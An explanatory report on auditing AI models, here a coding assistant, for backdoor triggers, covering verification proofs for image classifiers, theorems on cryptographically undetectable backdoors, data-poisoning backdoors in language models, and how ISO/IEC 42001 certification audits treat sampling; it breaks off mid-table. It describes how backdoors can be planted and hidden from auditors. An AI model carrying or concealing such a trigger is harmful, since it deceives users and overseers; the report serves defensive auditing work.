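A proof over a defined set of inputs can rule out triggers that sampling would miss. Researchers have produced such proofs for small image classifiers. Other researchers have proved that, for some models, no practical audit can determine whether a backdoor is present.

### Proving that no small stamp works

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) studied networks that read handwritten digits. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel stamp that covers the same part of every picture and makes the network answer with one target digit, whatever the picture shows. A 28 × 28 pixel picture has 676 places for the stamp, and with 256 shades per pixel there are about 3 × 10²⁴ possible triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 100 billion years.

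Pham and Sun avoid listing the stamps by working with ranges of values:

1. Draw a few pictures at random, for example five.
2. Choose a position for the stamp and let each of its nine pixels take any value from black to white.
3. Calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit of the network could take, ending with the scores for the ten digits.
4. Check whether any single stamp could make the target digit score highest on all five pictures. If none could at any position, the set of pictures is safe.
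5. Repeat with new random sets until the evidence is strong enough.

The third step, abstract interpretation, calculates the range of values each unit can take across all possible stamps. Suppose a unit doubles the value of a stamp pixel and subtracts 0.5. The pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the result lies between −0.5 and 1.5. If the final ranges put the target digit's score at 3 or less and another digit's score at 4 or more, no stamp in that position works on that picture. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the method sometimes fails to clear a safe set, but it never clears an unsafe one.

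The last step is statistical. A stamp that works on 90% of pictures would work on all five pictures in a random set about 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, so at most about 41% of the sets could be safe. If the method proves that far more than 41% are safe, the auditor can conclude, with a small chance of error, that no such stamp exists. In one example network, this took 95 sets for the target digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2, the hardest case. The conclusion is part proof and part sampling, because the method rules out every possible stamp but checks only a sample of the pictures.

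Pham and Sun ran the full procedure on six tiny networks, with three or five hidden layers of 10 or 50 units each. They proved that three of the networks had no trigger with a 90% success rate for any of the ten target digits, and that a fourth had none for nine of them. This took between half an hour and eight hours per network. The run on one of the others reached the ten-hour limit. Proving the absence of weaker triggers, with an 80% success rate, took longer, and more runs timed out. In one network trained only on clean data, the method found working stamps for two target digits.

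The proof does not cover a trigger that changes from picture to picture, or one larger than the declared stamp.

### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for image models and a condition under which it is certain to catch a backdoor. The auditor takes one picture from each class, makes 1,024 copies with random noise added, and records how the model classifies them. In a clean model with four classes, each class gets about a quarter of the copies. If a small trigger can make the model put any picture in the attacker's class, every picture is close to a version that the model puts in that class. The noise therefore pushes some copies into the attacker's class, which gets more than its share.

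To learn what share is normal, the auditor trains a group of clean models on a small set of trusted pictures. The detector raises an alarm if the suspect model's largest share is higher than nearly all of theirs. It is certain to do so if

Δ < σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

where Δ is the most that the trigger changes any of the chosen pictures, σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the share that sets off the alarm. A robust trigger still works when noise is added, and π measures this: it is the share of noisy copies with the trigger that still land in the attacker's class, for the picture where that share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, the detector is certain to catch a trigger with π = 95% if it changes the pictures by less than 1.9. With π = 70%, the limit falls to 0.78.

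If the detector raises no alarm, the auditor can rule out every trigger that meets this condition without listing them. On four image datasets, the condition covered up to 98%, 84%, 98% and 40% of the small random triggers that Xiang and colleagues planted. The detector caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% on the same datasets. For an ordinary square patch on traffic signs, it caught 90% of the backdoors, but the condition covered at most 15% because the patch changes the image too much.

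The guarantee also limits the false positive rate, and this limit approaches 5% as the number of clean comparison models grows. The auditor can make the detector more sensitive by ignoring the highest fifth of the clean models' scores, but this raises the limit to 24%. With that setting, the detector wrongly flagged 25% of the clean models in one collection.

The method assumes a single trigger and a single target class. It cannot certify against triggers that subtly warp each image in a different way, although Xiang and colleagues found that adding noise to the images often stops such triggers from working.

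### What a proof about a language model would need

Verification research has continued since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports on the latest round of a yearly contest between verification tools. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) covers transformers, the type of network behind language models.

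The main obstacle to proving absence in a language model is the number of possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tool that can only query the model may have to try every input in the set, which is impractical for all but the shortest prompts. A proof is practical only if the set has a compact description that the tool can reason about. Pham and Sun's stamps have such a description, because each stamp is nine numbers between 0 and 1, but tokens do not form a natural range like this.

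Developers could make proofs easier by training a model so that small changes to its input can cause only small changes to its output. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, such training reduces accuracy too much for the weak guarantees it provides.

A proof also needs an exact definition of the unwanted behaviour. For the digit networks, it is that the target digit scores highest. No formula captures "this code contains a security flaw", so a proof about the coding assistant would need a narrower condition, such as "the code never calls a particular function".

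An auditor may not need special tools to check a short list of inputs. If the assistant runs at temperature zero and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one run per prompt is enough. Testing each of the 50,000 single tokens in Class A once, with one coding task, would then cover that list completely. The auditor would still have to trust the check that looks for flaws, and the result would not apply to other tasks or higher temperatures.

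### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly keep the ability to get any application approved by slightly changing its details, such as the last digits of the amount.

They proved that if the bank can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier so well that no efficient test will find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. A test or algorithm is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger. They also proved that, for two simple kinds of network, the company can hide a backdoor from a bank that has all the weights and the training data. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems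 are too hard for any efficient algorithm, as much of modern cryptography does.

Two later papers extended these results. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers of standard design. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a restricted class of deep networks where even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor. The first paper also mentions an earlier result that covers language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that remains impractical.

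These theorems are compatible with the proofs for digit classifiers. A sound proof method never clears a model with a backdoor. If an efficient, sound method regularly cleared clean models of the same kind, it would distinguish the two groups, which the theorems rule out. For the models the theorems cover, such a method can therefore clear almost none of the clean ones.

If an audit flags 5% of clean models, it will also flag about 5% of models with an undetectable backdoor, so passing the audit is no evidence that a model lacks one.

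Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could add random noise to each application, which disrupts a backdoor that depends on small changes, but it would need to know how small the changes are, and a company that knew about the noise could design the backdoor to withstand it. The bank could also train the model further, but the backdoor hidden from queries can survive further training.

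Another defence is to verify the training. In the result about weights, the dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training therefore has to cover the random numbers too, for example by having the customer supply them.

### Judging one input at a time

Because detecting a backdoor in a whole model can be impossible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which a defender judges one input while the model is in use. They describe a game played with functions that answer yes or no:

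1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an ordinary function.
2. Chance picks one input from that population as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer on the trigger changes. The alteration may change the answers to at most a share ε of the population.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

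The defender could not win the game if the attacker could choose the trigger in advance. Suppose every available function returns "yes" for exactly one input. The attacker could start with a function that returns "yes" for the trigger, then move the "yes" to another input. Whether or not the attacker had changed the function, the defender would almost always see a function with one "yes" and an input for which it returns "no". The game prevents this by picking the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Real attackers can choose their own triggers, so the game's guarantees do not apply directly to them.

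The defender's chance of winning depends on how flexible the available functions are. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible combination of yes and no. Take the functions that answer yes to every number above some cut-off. They can label a single number either way, but none of them can answer yes to one number and no to a larger one, so the VC dimension is 1.

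Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if the fraction of answers the backdoor may change is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor may change one answer in a million, their formulas give the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning. If it may change one in a thousand, an attacker can limit the defender's chance to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

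The defender wins by relearning the function from a sample of its answers. A backdoor that changes very few answers will probably not affect the sample, so the relearned function gives the original answer on the trigger, and its disagreement with the backdoored function reveals the backdoor. Although a rare trigger is hard for an auditor to find, it makes the defender's job easier in this game.

The general strategy takes far too long to run on large problems. Faster strategies exist for functions that a computer can learn efficiently, but under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient strategy works for all logical circuits of manageable size. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of backdoor used in that proof, but they find it more plausible that a trained model could be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

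### Detection without knowledge of the attack

Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector works against every attack. This holds even if the auditor has the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data is distributed, so collecting more clean examples does not help.

If the number of possible training examples is finite, detection becomes possible once the training set is large enough, but the required size is usually far too large to be practical. For greyscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, the formula for this size gives a number with more than 900 digits, assuming that the detector is wrong at most 5% of the time and that poisoned data overlaps with clean data by up to a tenth. The required size is practical only for the smallest tables of data.

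An auditor who knows the attack, including how both the clean and the poisoned data are distributed, can use a standard statistical test to decide which distribution the training set came from. How well the test works depends on how different the distributions are, how much of the data is poisoned and how large the training set is.

### Backdoors learned from data

Khilar points out that the cryptographic results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Someone who only posts poisoned text on the internet doesn't have that control. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters.

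A backdoor needs a rule for deciding which inputs count as triggers. An attacker who poisons data can teach the model this rule only through examples, by pairing some inputs with the unwanted answer and others with normal answers. If the model then gives the unwanted answer to new triggers, it has learned the rule from those examples. This attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples could recover any planted rule by running the same training.

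Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker and the defender had the same number of labelled examples. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

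| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all 16 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers, so there was no working backdoor for the defender to recover. Kaneko also tested three published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns, and the defender recovered their rules about as accurately as the attacker had planted them.

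This argument offers little help to an auditor who has found nothing, because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing search method that was given the model's fixed response. These examples were enough to recover triggers made of up to eight separate phrases, though recovery often took more examples than the attacker had used. With ten phrases, most attempts failed. The theorem also covers only recovering the rule, and Kaneko treats detecting that a backdoor exists as a separate problem. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the poisoned inputs around a secret.

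Kaneko's argument is also not an answer to Pichler and colleagues. Their attacker poisons data too, but their auditor has no examples of triggers, as is usual after a clean audit. The argument would be more useful after an incident, when a company has logs of the prompts that caused the behaviour and wants to find out what else would cause it.

### Which claims survive

The table shows how these results affect the six claims that an auditor could make about a model.

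| Claim | Effect of the results |
|---|---|
| Nothing seen in these runs | No effect, because the claim only records what happened |
| No trigger in a fully tested list | No effect, and the claim amounts to a proof if the answers never vary and the check is exact |
| A rate below p over a declared distribution | The claim still holds, but a backdoor like those of Goldwasser and colleagues would leave the rate almost unchanged |
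| A procedure of known sensitivity found nothing | Pichler and colleagues limit the claim to stated kinds of attack, and it is no evidence against an undetectable backdoor |
| A proof over a defined set | Pham and Sun and Xiang and colleagues achieved versions of this for image classifiers, but no efficient method can do it where the undetectability theorems apply |
| No trigger at all | No efficient audit can establish this for the models those theorems cover |

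In Christiano and colleagues' result, the defender judges a single input and never declares the model free of triggered behaviour, so the result does not support any of the six claims. It is relevant to a company that wants to monitor the coding assistant while it is in use.

For the coding assistant, the supplier is a more serious concern than a stranger who poisons public text, because the supplier controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the data. The company could limit the supplier's extra control by requiring a verifiable record of the fine-tuning that covers all three. The supplier could still plant a backdoor through the data, but could no longer edit the weights afterwards or choose the random numbers without risking discovery.

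## How ISO/IEC 42001 and related audit standards treat findings based on samples

If the supplier of the coding assistant holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditors examined a sample of the supplier's records and activities, but they may never have prompted the assistant. The certificate may still reassure the company. The auditors had to warn the supplier that a sample can mislead, but they did not have to calculate how much theirs could have missed.

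### How the standards fit together

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work. Four documents govern the certification and auditing of AI management systems.

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Requirements for an organisation's AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 | Requirements for bodies that certify management systems of any kind |
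| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Further requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO 19011:2026 | Guidance on auditing management systems |

The supplier has to meet the requirements in the first document, and the certification body has to meet those in the second and third. The fourth, ISO 19011, is only guidance. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) mainly covers organisations' audits of themselves or their suppliers, and refers certification bodies to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for their requirements. It would be the main guide if the company sent its own auditor to the supplier.

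Accreditation bodies, such as India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), check certification bodies. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist dated April 2026, reproduces the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 clause by clause. A certification body that wants accreditation has to show which of its procedures meets each requirement.

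The oldest of the four documents, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), better known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, is still in force. ISO last confirmed it in 2020 and still listed it as current in June 2026. By then ISO had also closed a review of it, which can lead to a revision. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025. The fourth edition of ISO 19011 followed on 27 May 2026, according to the Japanese Standards Association's briefing *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026).

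A first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the design of the management system, mostly from documents. In stage 2 they check whether the organisation puts the system into practice and follows its own policies and procedures. They return for a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year, and for a full recertification audit in the third year.

### What certification auditors must do about sampling

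ISO/IEC 17021-1 deals with sampling at five points in an audit, all of which appear in NABCB's checklist:

1. At the opening meeting, the audit team explains the methods it will use to audit from samples (clause 9.4.2).
2. During the audit, the team obtains information "by appropriate sampling" and verifies it before treating it as evidence (9.4.4.1).
3. Before the closing meeting, the team agrees its conclusions, allowing for the uncertainty that any audit involves (9.4.6).
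4. At the closing meeting, the team tells the client that the evidence came from a sample and that this introduces some uncertainty (9.4.7.2).
5. The written report includes or refers to a disclaimer that auditing relies on a sample of the available information (9.4.8.2).

None of these clauses defines "appropriate" or sets a sample size, a confidence level or a tolerable error. The most specific sampling rule applies to clients that do the same work at several sites. If the certification body visits only some of the sites, it must document the reasons for its sampling plan.

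The company might never see the disclaimer, because the certification body gives the report to its client, the supplier. The certificate must state the scope, the standard and the expiry date, but it does not have to include a warning about sampling. Anyone can ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. The company would normally need the supplier's consent to see the report, so it should ask for it before relying on the certificate.

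### Judgement-based and statistical samples

ISO 19011 gives more detail on how to choose a sample. Its 2026 edition keeps an evidence-based approach as one of seven principles of auditing, and the main changes listed in its foreword concern remote auditing. The January 2025 draft, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), advises auditors under that principle to work from samples because their time and resources are limited. It adds that the use of sampling is "closely related to the confidence" that an audit's conclusions deserve.

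The draft describes two kinds of sample. For a judgement-based sample, auditors use their experience to decide what to examine, perhaps choosing the riskiest projects or those that changed most. The drawback, according to ISO, is that auditors cannot statistically estimate the uncertainty in the findings. For a statistical sample, auditors choose items by a probability-based method and decide in advance how much risk of a misleading sample they will accept. A risk of 5% corresponds to a confidence level of 95%.

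Suppose the supplier approved 2,000 batches of training data last year. An auditor picks 60 of the approvals at random and finds them all complete. The auditor can then conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most about 95 of the 2,000 are incomplete. Picking the 60 by judgement might be more useful, because the auditor could concentrate on new data sources, but the result would not support this calculation.

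Sampling records is a good way to find common failures. If the supplier skips one approval in five, a random sample of 20 will miss the problem only about 1% of the time. But if an employee forged a single approval to let in poisoned data, the same sample will miss it 99% of the time. Auditors who want to find one forged record need a lead, such as a complaint or a file whose hash has changed.

The distinction also applies to the model audit of the coding assistant. The million random pairs in Class B are a statistical sample, and the 5,000 written cases in Class C are a judgement-based one. In Class A, the auditor tried all 50,000 tokens but sampled the coding tasks and the model's varying answers.

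For a statistical sample, the draft advises auditors to record the population, the criteria for judging each item, the statistical methods, the number of items and the results. Someone auditing an AI model could use the same list. The opening clause of the 2026 edition allows the standard to be used for other types of audit if those responsible give special consideration to the competence needed. For a trigger search, the auditor would also have to record the search's measured sensitivity, since a trigger token can be in the sample and still go undetected.

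### What "no nonconformity found" means

ISO defines a nonconformity as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement". ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors who record one to name the specific requirement and describe the evidence in detail. A finding of no nonconformity therefore means that the auditors saw no unmet requirement in the sample they examined.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for what an organisation does, including assessing risks, defining tests and keeping records. An organisation can do all of this properly and still release a model with a trigger that its tests missed, while one that neglects its records can release a model that has no trigger.

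An organisation could bring the model itself into the audit by adopting a stricter policy, such as "We do not release models with known triggered behaviour". Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditors must confirm in stage 2 that the client follows its own policies. If they saw an internal report of a working trigger in a released model, they could record a nonconformity. But the clauses on sampling would not require them to look for a trigger themselves. ISO/IEC 17021-1 names interviews, observation and the review of documents and records as methods for gathering information. The list is open-ended, so it permits testing a model without requiring it.

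The sampling clauses also leave out the main things a reader needs to interpret a clean model test. They don't specify a search space, set a minimum sensitivity or require an upper limit on the rate of the behaviour. The standard disclaimer would be equally true of a model test with a hundred prompts or a hundred million. It is still worth including, but the reader also needs the trigger classes, the number of runs and the miss rate for planted triggers.

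### Where a trigger audit fits into ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation can use the results of a trigger audit as evidence for several parts of ISO/IEC 42001. The main clauses, 4 to 10, apply to every certified organisation. Annex A lists possible controls, which are measures for dealing with risk. The organisation compares its own controls with this list and records its choices, with reasons, in a statement of applicability.

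| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the organisation does | What a trigger audit can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 6.1.2 and 8.2, AI risk assessment | Identifies and evaluates its AI risks, and repeats this at planned intervals or after significant changes | The trigger classes that remain untested, and the miss rate for each tested class |
| Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3, AI risk treatment | Chooses measures against those risks and checks that they work | The results of blind tests with planted triggers |
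| Control A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Defines tests for its AI systems and criteria for using them | The search procedure, the threshold and the results |
| Control A.7.5, data provenance | Records where its data came from | A list of training data with no documented origin |
| Control A.10.3, suppliers | Checks that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI | Findings about a model or dataset that somebody else produced |

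The methods in the earlier sections are most relevant to clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a supplier to verify that its risk treatments are effective. If a supplier treats the risk of triggers by running a scanner, a scan that finds nothing can't show that the treatment is effective. A certification auditor could reasonably ask how the supplier knows that the scanner works. A blind test with planted triggers would be a good answer, although the standard sets no minimum detection rate.

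The statement of applicability matters because an organisation can leave out a control if it can justify doing so. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement it relies on. The company should ask the supplier for that version. If the supplier left out the control on data provenance, for example, the auditors may not have looked at where its training data came from.

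### A worked example: the supplier shows the auditor a clean scan

Suppose the supplier's procedure requires a trigger scan before every release. The scan places each possible token, one at a time, in front of three coding tasks. An engineer outside the development team compares the results with a fixed threshold and signs a report that gives the hash of the scanned file. The supplier made 24 releases last year, including the coding assistant. A certification auditor asks for the reports on six of them, and the supplier produces a clean report for the assistant.

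The auditor can check that the engineer signed this report before the release. They can ask someone to compute the hash of the released file on the spot and compare it with the one in the report. They can also check that the logs contain about 150,000 runs, with three tasks for each of 50,000 tokens, and interview the engineer to find out whether they understand the threshold and have the authority to stop a release.

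The next table shows how the auditor would probably classify various discoveries, assuming that the supplier has adopted the Annex A controls.

| What the auditor discovers | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| One of the six releases has no scan report | Nonconformity, because the supplier did not follow its own procedure |
| The hash in the report does not match the released file | Nonconformity, because the supplier released a file that it had not scanned |
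| The procedure gives no threshold for passing the scan | Nonconformity against A.6.2.4 |
| Nobody recorded the origin of a fine-tuning dataset | Nonconformity against A.7.5 |
| The scan covers only single tokens, and the risk assessment explains why the supplier accepts the remaining risk | No nonconformity |
| A scan found a working trigger, and the supplier stopped the release as its procedure requires | No nonconformity |

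The last two rows show how much the auditor's finding can differ from the state of a model. In the last row, a model has a trigger, but the supplier's response to it is evidence that the management system works. In the row above, the supplier conforms even though the scan could not find most triggers. That finding would be different if the supplier's own risk assessment had rated longer trigger phrases as an unacceptable risk and the supplier had done nothing about them.

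An auditor who knows that the scan is weak has few ways to respond. If the supplier meets the requirements, the auditor can note an opportunity for improvement. But ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from recommending specific solutions for a client's AI systems, because they would later have to audit their own advice, so the auditor could not tell the supplier to adopt a particular scanner.

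The sample of six releases can also miss violations. If the supplier had broken its own rule by leaving two of the 24 releases unscanned, a random sample of six would include neither of them 55% of the time, and the auditor would report no nonconformity. Even if the auditor had found one, the supplier might still get its certificate. Certification bodies must verify that a client has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one they need only accept the client's plan to correct it.

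The auditor has confirmed that the supplier ran the scan it described on the file it released, and that the supplier's report matches its logs. The auditor has not established whether the scan would have caught a single-token trigger that works only occasionally, or whether the code checks detect the flaw an attacker would choose. The auditor also has not tested longer phrases, dates or topics as triggers. The assistant may have inherited a trigger from the public model it is built on.

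If the auditor found strong evidence of a live backdoor, they would have to report it to the supplier and, if possible, to the certification body, but they would have no general duty to tell the company. Unless the law or a contract requires disclosure, confidentiality rules bar the certification body from passing on information about a client without the client's written consent. The company can use its own contract to require the supplier to report any triggered behaviour that the supplier or its auditors discover.

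### When the supplier withholds code or data

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must ask before the audit whether the client will withhold any relevant information because it is confidential or sensitive. NABCB's text of clause 8.4.2 lists access to source code and raw data as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client arranges access.

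This rule prevents a supplier from hiding whatever it likes and still receiving a certificate, but it only requires that the auditors can assess the management system. A certification body might reasonably decide that it can check how the supplier approves training data by reading the approval records, without opening the data. A trigger audit without access to the training data would lose one of its best sources of evidence, as the blind test by Marks and colleagues suggested.

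The company should therefore ask which information the supplier withheld and why the certification body decided it did not need that information. The answers would also help a model auditor, who may have to work under the same restrictions.

### What the supplier may say about its certificate

The rules on advertising are stricter than the rules on sampling. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services (ISO/IEC 42006, clause 8.2.2). Under clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the supplier may not put the certification mark on a product, use it in any way that readers might take to mean that the product conforms, or suggest that the certification body has certified a product.

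The coding assistant's supplier could write "our company has an AI management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001", naming itself and the certification body. It could not call the assistant "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" or use the certificate to support a claim that the assistant has no backdoors.

Clients may not put the certification mark on laboratory test reports either, because readers might assume that the certification body had checked the results. A supplier that publishes a laboratory's report of a scan that found no triggers must therefore leave the mark off it.

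The certification body must act if a client breaks these rules. It can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the breach or go to court. A company that sees a misleading advertisement can complain to the certification body, which must investigate complaints about its certified clients.

### Certifying or testing the model itself

A buyer who wants an independent finding about the assistant needs a different kind of assessment, such as product certification, in which an independent body decides whether a particular product meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC 17065 governs the bodies that do this. In July 2026 a revised version was awaiting its final vote, and JSA describes the changes as mainly updates to definitions, references and common text. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European technical report on how ISO/IEC 17065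 could apply to independent certification of high-risk AI systems.

A certification scheme sets the requirements a product has to meet, the tests, and the rules for deciding whether it passes, rather than ISO/IEC 17065 itself. A scheme for triggers could require that none of 50,000 single tokens raises the rate of flawed code by more than a stated amount on a stated set of tasks. It could also require the tests to have caught a minimum share of planted triggers.

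The draft ISO/IEC 42007, *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes*, offers guidance for people who write such schemes for AI systems themselves. Public comment on the August 2026 draft closed on 3 November (DIN, 2026). DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067, the general standard on certification schemes.

The draft ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the AI system under assessment, as a proposal for a further standard, published by the British standards body BSI, points out. One certificate for "the coding assistant" might therefore apply to a single file of weights, and another to the whole service, including the operator's instructions and any tools. Only the second certificate could then cover a trigger in the operator's instructions.

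A second option is laboratory testing under ISO/IEC 17025, which sets requirements for the competence of testing laboratories and comes closer than the management-system standards to what a trigger audit needs. A laboratory must validate any method it has developed itself, with evidence that the method suits its purpose, and must evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. Its report must clearly identify the item tested and state that the results relate only to that item.

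For a trigger search, validation would mean a blind test on a mix of clean models and models with planted triggers. In chemistry, a laboratory may establish the smallest amount of a substance that its method can detect. The equivalent for the coding assistant would be the lowest firing rate at which the search reliably finds a trigger. ISO/IEC 17025 sets no figure for this because it covers laboratories of every kind. Accreditation covers only a defined list of tests, so a laboratory accredited to test network equipment has not shown that it can search a language model for triggers.

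ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 is a technical specification that applies an existing series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. A tester could use it to plan and document a trigger search, but would still have to choose the trigger classes and measure the search's sensitivity. Following the specification does not result in a certificate.

These options can be used together. A laboratory could test the assistant by a method it has validated, and a product certification body could use the results to decide whether the assistant meets a scheme's requirements. According to JSA, ISO/IEC 42007 is being developed to combine product certification with management-system certification, because AI systems keep learning and changing. The product certificate would cover the assistant as tested, and the management-system certificate would cover how the supplier tests and releases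 later versions.

### How much the certificate is worth

Certification of a management system has advantages for a company worried about triggers. ANAB's *Requirements for Bodies Providing Audit and Certification of Management Systems* describes it as one way to obtain assurance that an organisation has a working system for managing the relevant parts of its activities. Many of the ways a trigger could get into the coding assistant involve weak processes. An employee might download a tampered copy of the public model, or buy a dataset without asking who wrote it. Certification auditors are well placed to notice that nobody checks hashes or records where data came from, which a model auditor who receives only the finished file can't see.

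The certification body also returns to audit the supplier every year, whereas a model audit covers one file. If customers complain about a trigger, the certification body can arrange an audit at short notice. When it finds a nonconformity, it must require the supplier to analyse the cause, which could lead the supplier to fix both the affected model and the weakness that let in the poisoned data.

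To protect the auditors' independence, the certification body may not advise a client on AI management and then certify it, and the people who did the audit may not decide on the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs at least four years of experience in information technology or data protection and one year related to AI. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning. None of the requirements reproduced in NABCB's checklist mentions backdoors, but the certification body can bring in a technical expert to advise the team. The expert must work alongside an auditor and may not act as one.

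The main weakness is that the auditors depend heavily on what the supplier shows them. This works reasonably well for finding an honest supplier's mistakes. But a supplier that plants a trigger can keep excellent records of everything else and run the scan its procedure requires, knowing that the scan doesn't cover that trigger. To guard against this, the company would need the technical evidence about provenance and training.

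The certificate affects the prior probability of a trigger in the calculation for a clean model audit. If the company starts from 1% and judges that the supplier's well-run processes halve the risk, the prior falls to 0.5%. After a clean result from a procedure that flags 25 of 60 planted triggers, the probability is 0.29%, compared with 0.59% without the certificate. The halving is the company's own guess, because none of these standards provides a figure for how much certification reduces the risk. If the company's main fear is that the supplier itself planted the trigger, the certificate should hardly change the prior.

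## Writing the audit statement and deciding when it lapses

The auditor of the coding assistant now has the test results, a measured miss rate and a list of what nobody tested. The company may read only a page or two of the report, and the supplier may quote a single sentence from it, so the auditor has to state the limits of the tests next to the result.

### Two forms of conclusion

Accountants often have to report on matters they can only partly check. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules for this work. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on anything other than past financial accounts, such as whether a company has complied with a law, and allows two forms of conclusion.

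For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity broke the law. The auditor must state in the report that this assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, and normally describes the work in more detail.

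An auditor can combine the two forms by giving a separate conclusion on each aspect of the subject. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report that does so. If the auditor could not obtain enough evidence on some point, the conclusion can exclude that point with the words "except for". If the missing evidence could affect the whole subject, the auditor gives no conclusion, which accountants call a disclaimer.

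### Does either form suit a trigger search?

The limited form seems to suit a search that found nothing, but an auditor could write that nothing had come to their attention after trying ten prompts or ten million. IAASB addresses this by requiring limited assurance to be meaningful, which means that it raises readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Auditors normally judge this for themselves, because IAASB considers that they cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance.

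A trigger auditor can use the blind test to partly quantify how much assurance a clean result gives. The 5,000 written cases in Class C caught 6 of 20 planted triggers, so a clean result on them multiplies the odds of such a trigger by about 0.7, a modest but real reduction. A clean result on the random pairs in Class B leaves the odds of an exact pair almost unchanged, so limited assurance about exact pairs would not be meaningful, and the auditor should give no conclusion on them.

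The positive form suits Class A because the auditor tried every single token. The conclusion can cover only tokens that often trigger the behaviour, since three runs can easily miss one that rarely does.

An auditor cannot make an unlimited claim acceptable by choosing the weaker form, "nothing has come to our attention". Both forms require suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks that different auditors could apply with similar results, and the test of suitability is the same for both. The claim "the assistant contains no trigger" is unacceptable in either form because it gives an auditor no finite set of inputs to check.

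The standard also sets requirements for the auditor's independence and the firm's quality control. A technical auditor who uses only its wording should not write that the work was done "by reference to ISAE 3000", because the IAASB warns that such phrases may mislead readers.

### Ruling out deception by the supplier

A supplier that planted a trigger is also deceiving the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

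| Level | Typical work and access | What the auditor still cannot detect | Rough cost |
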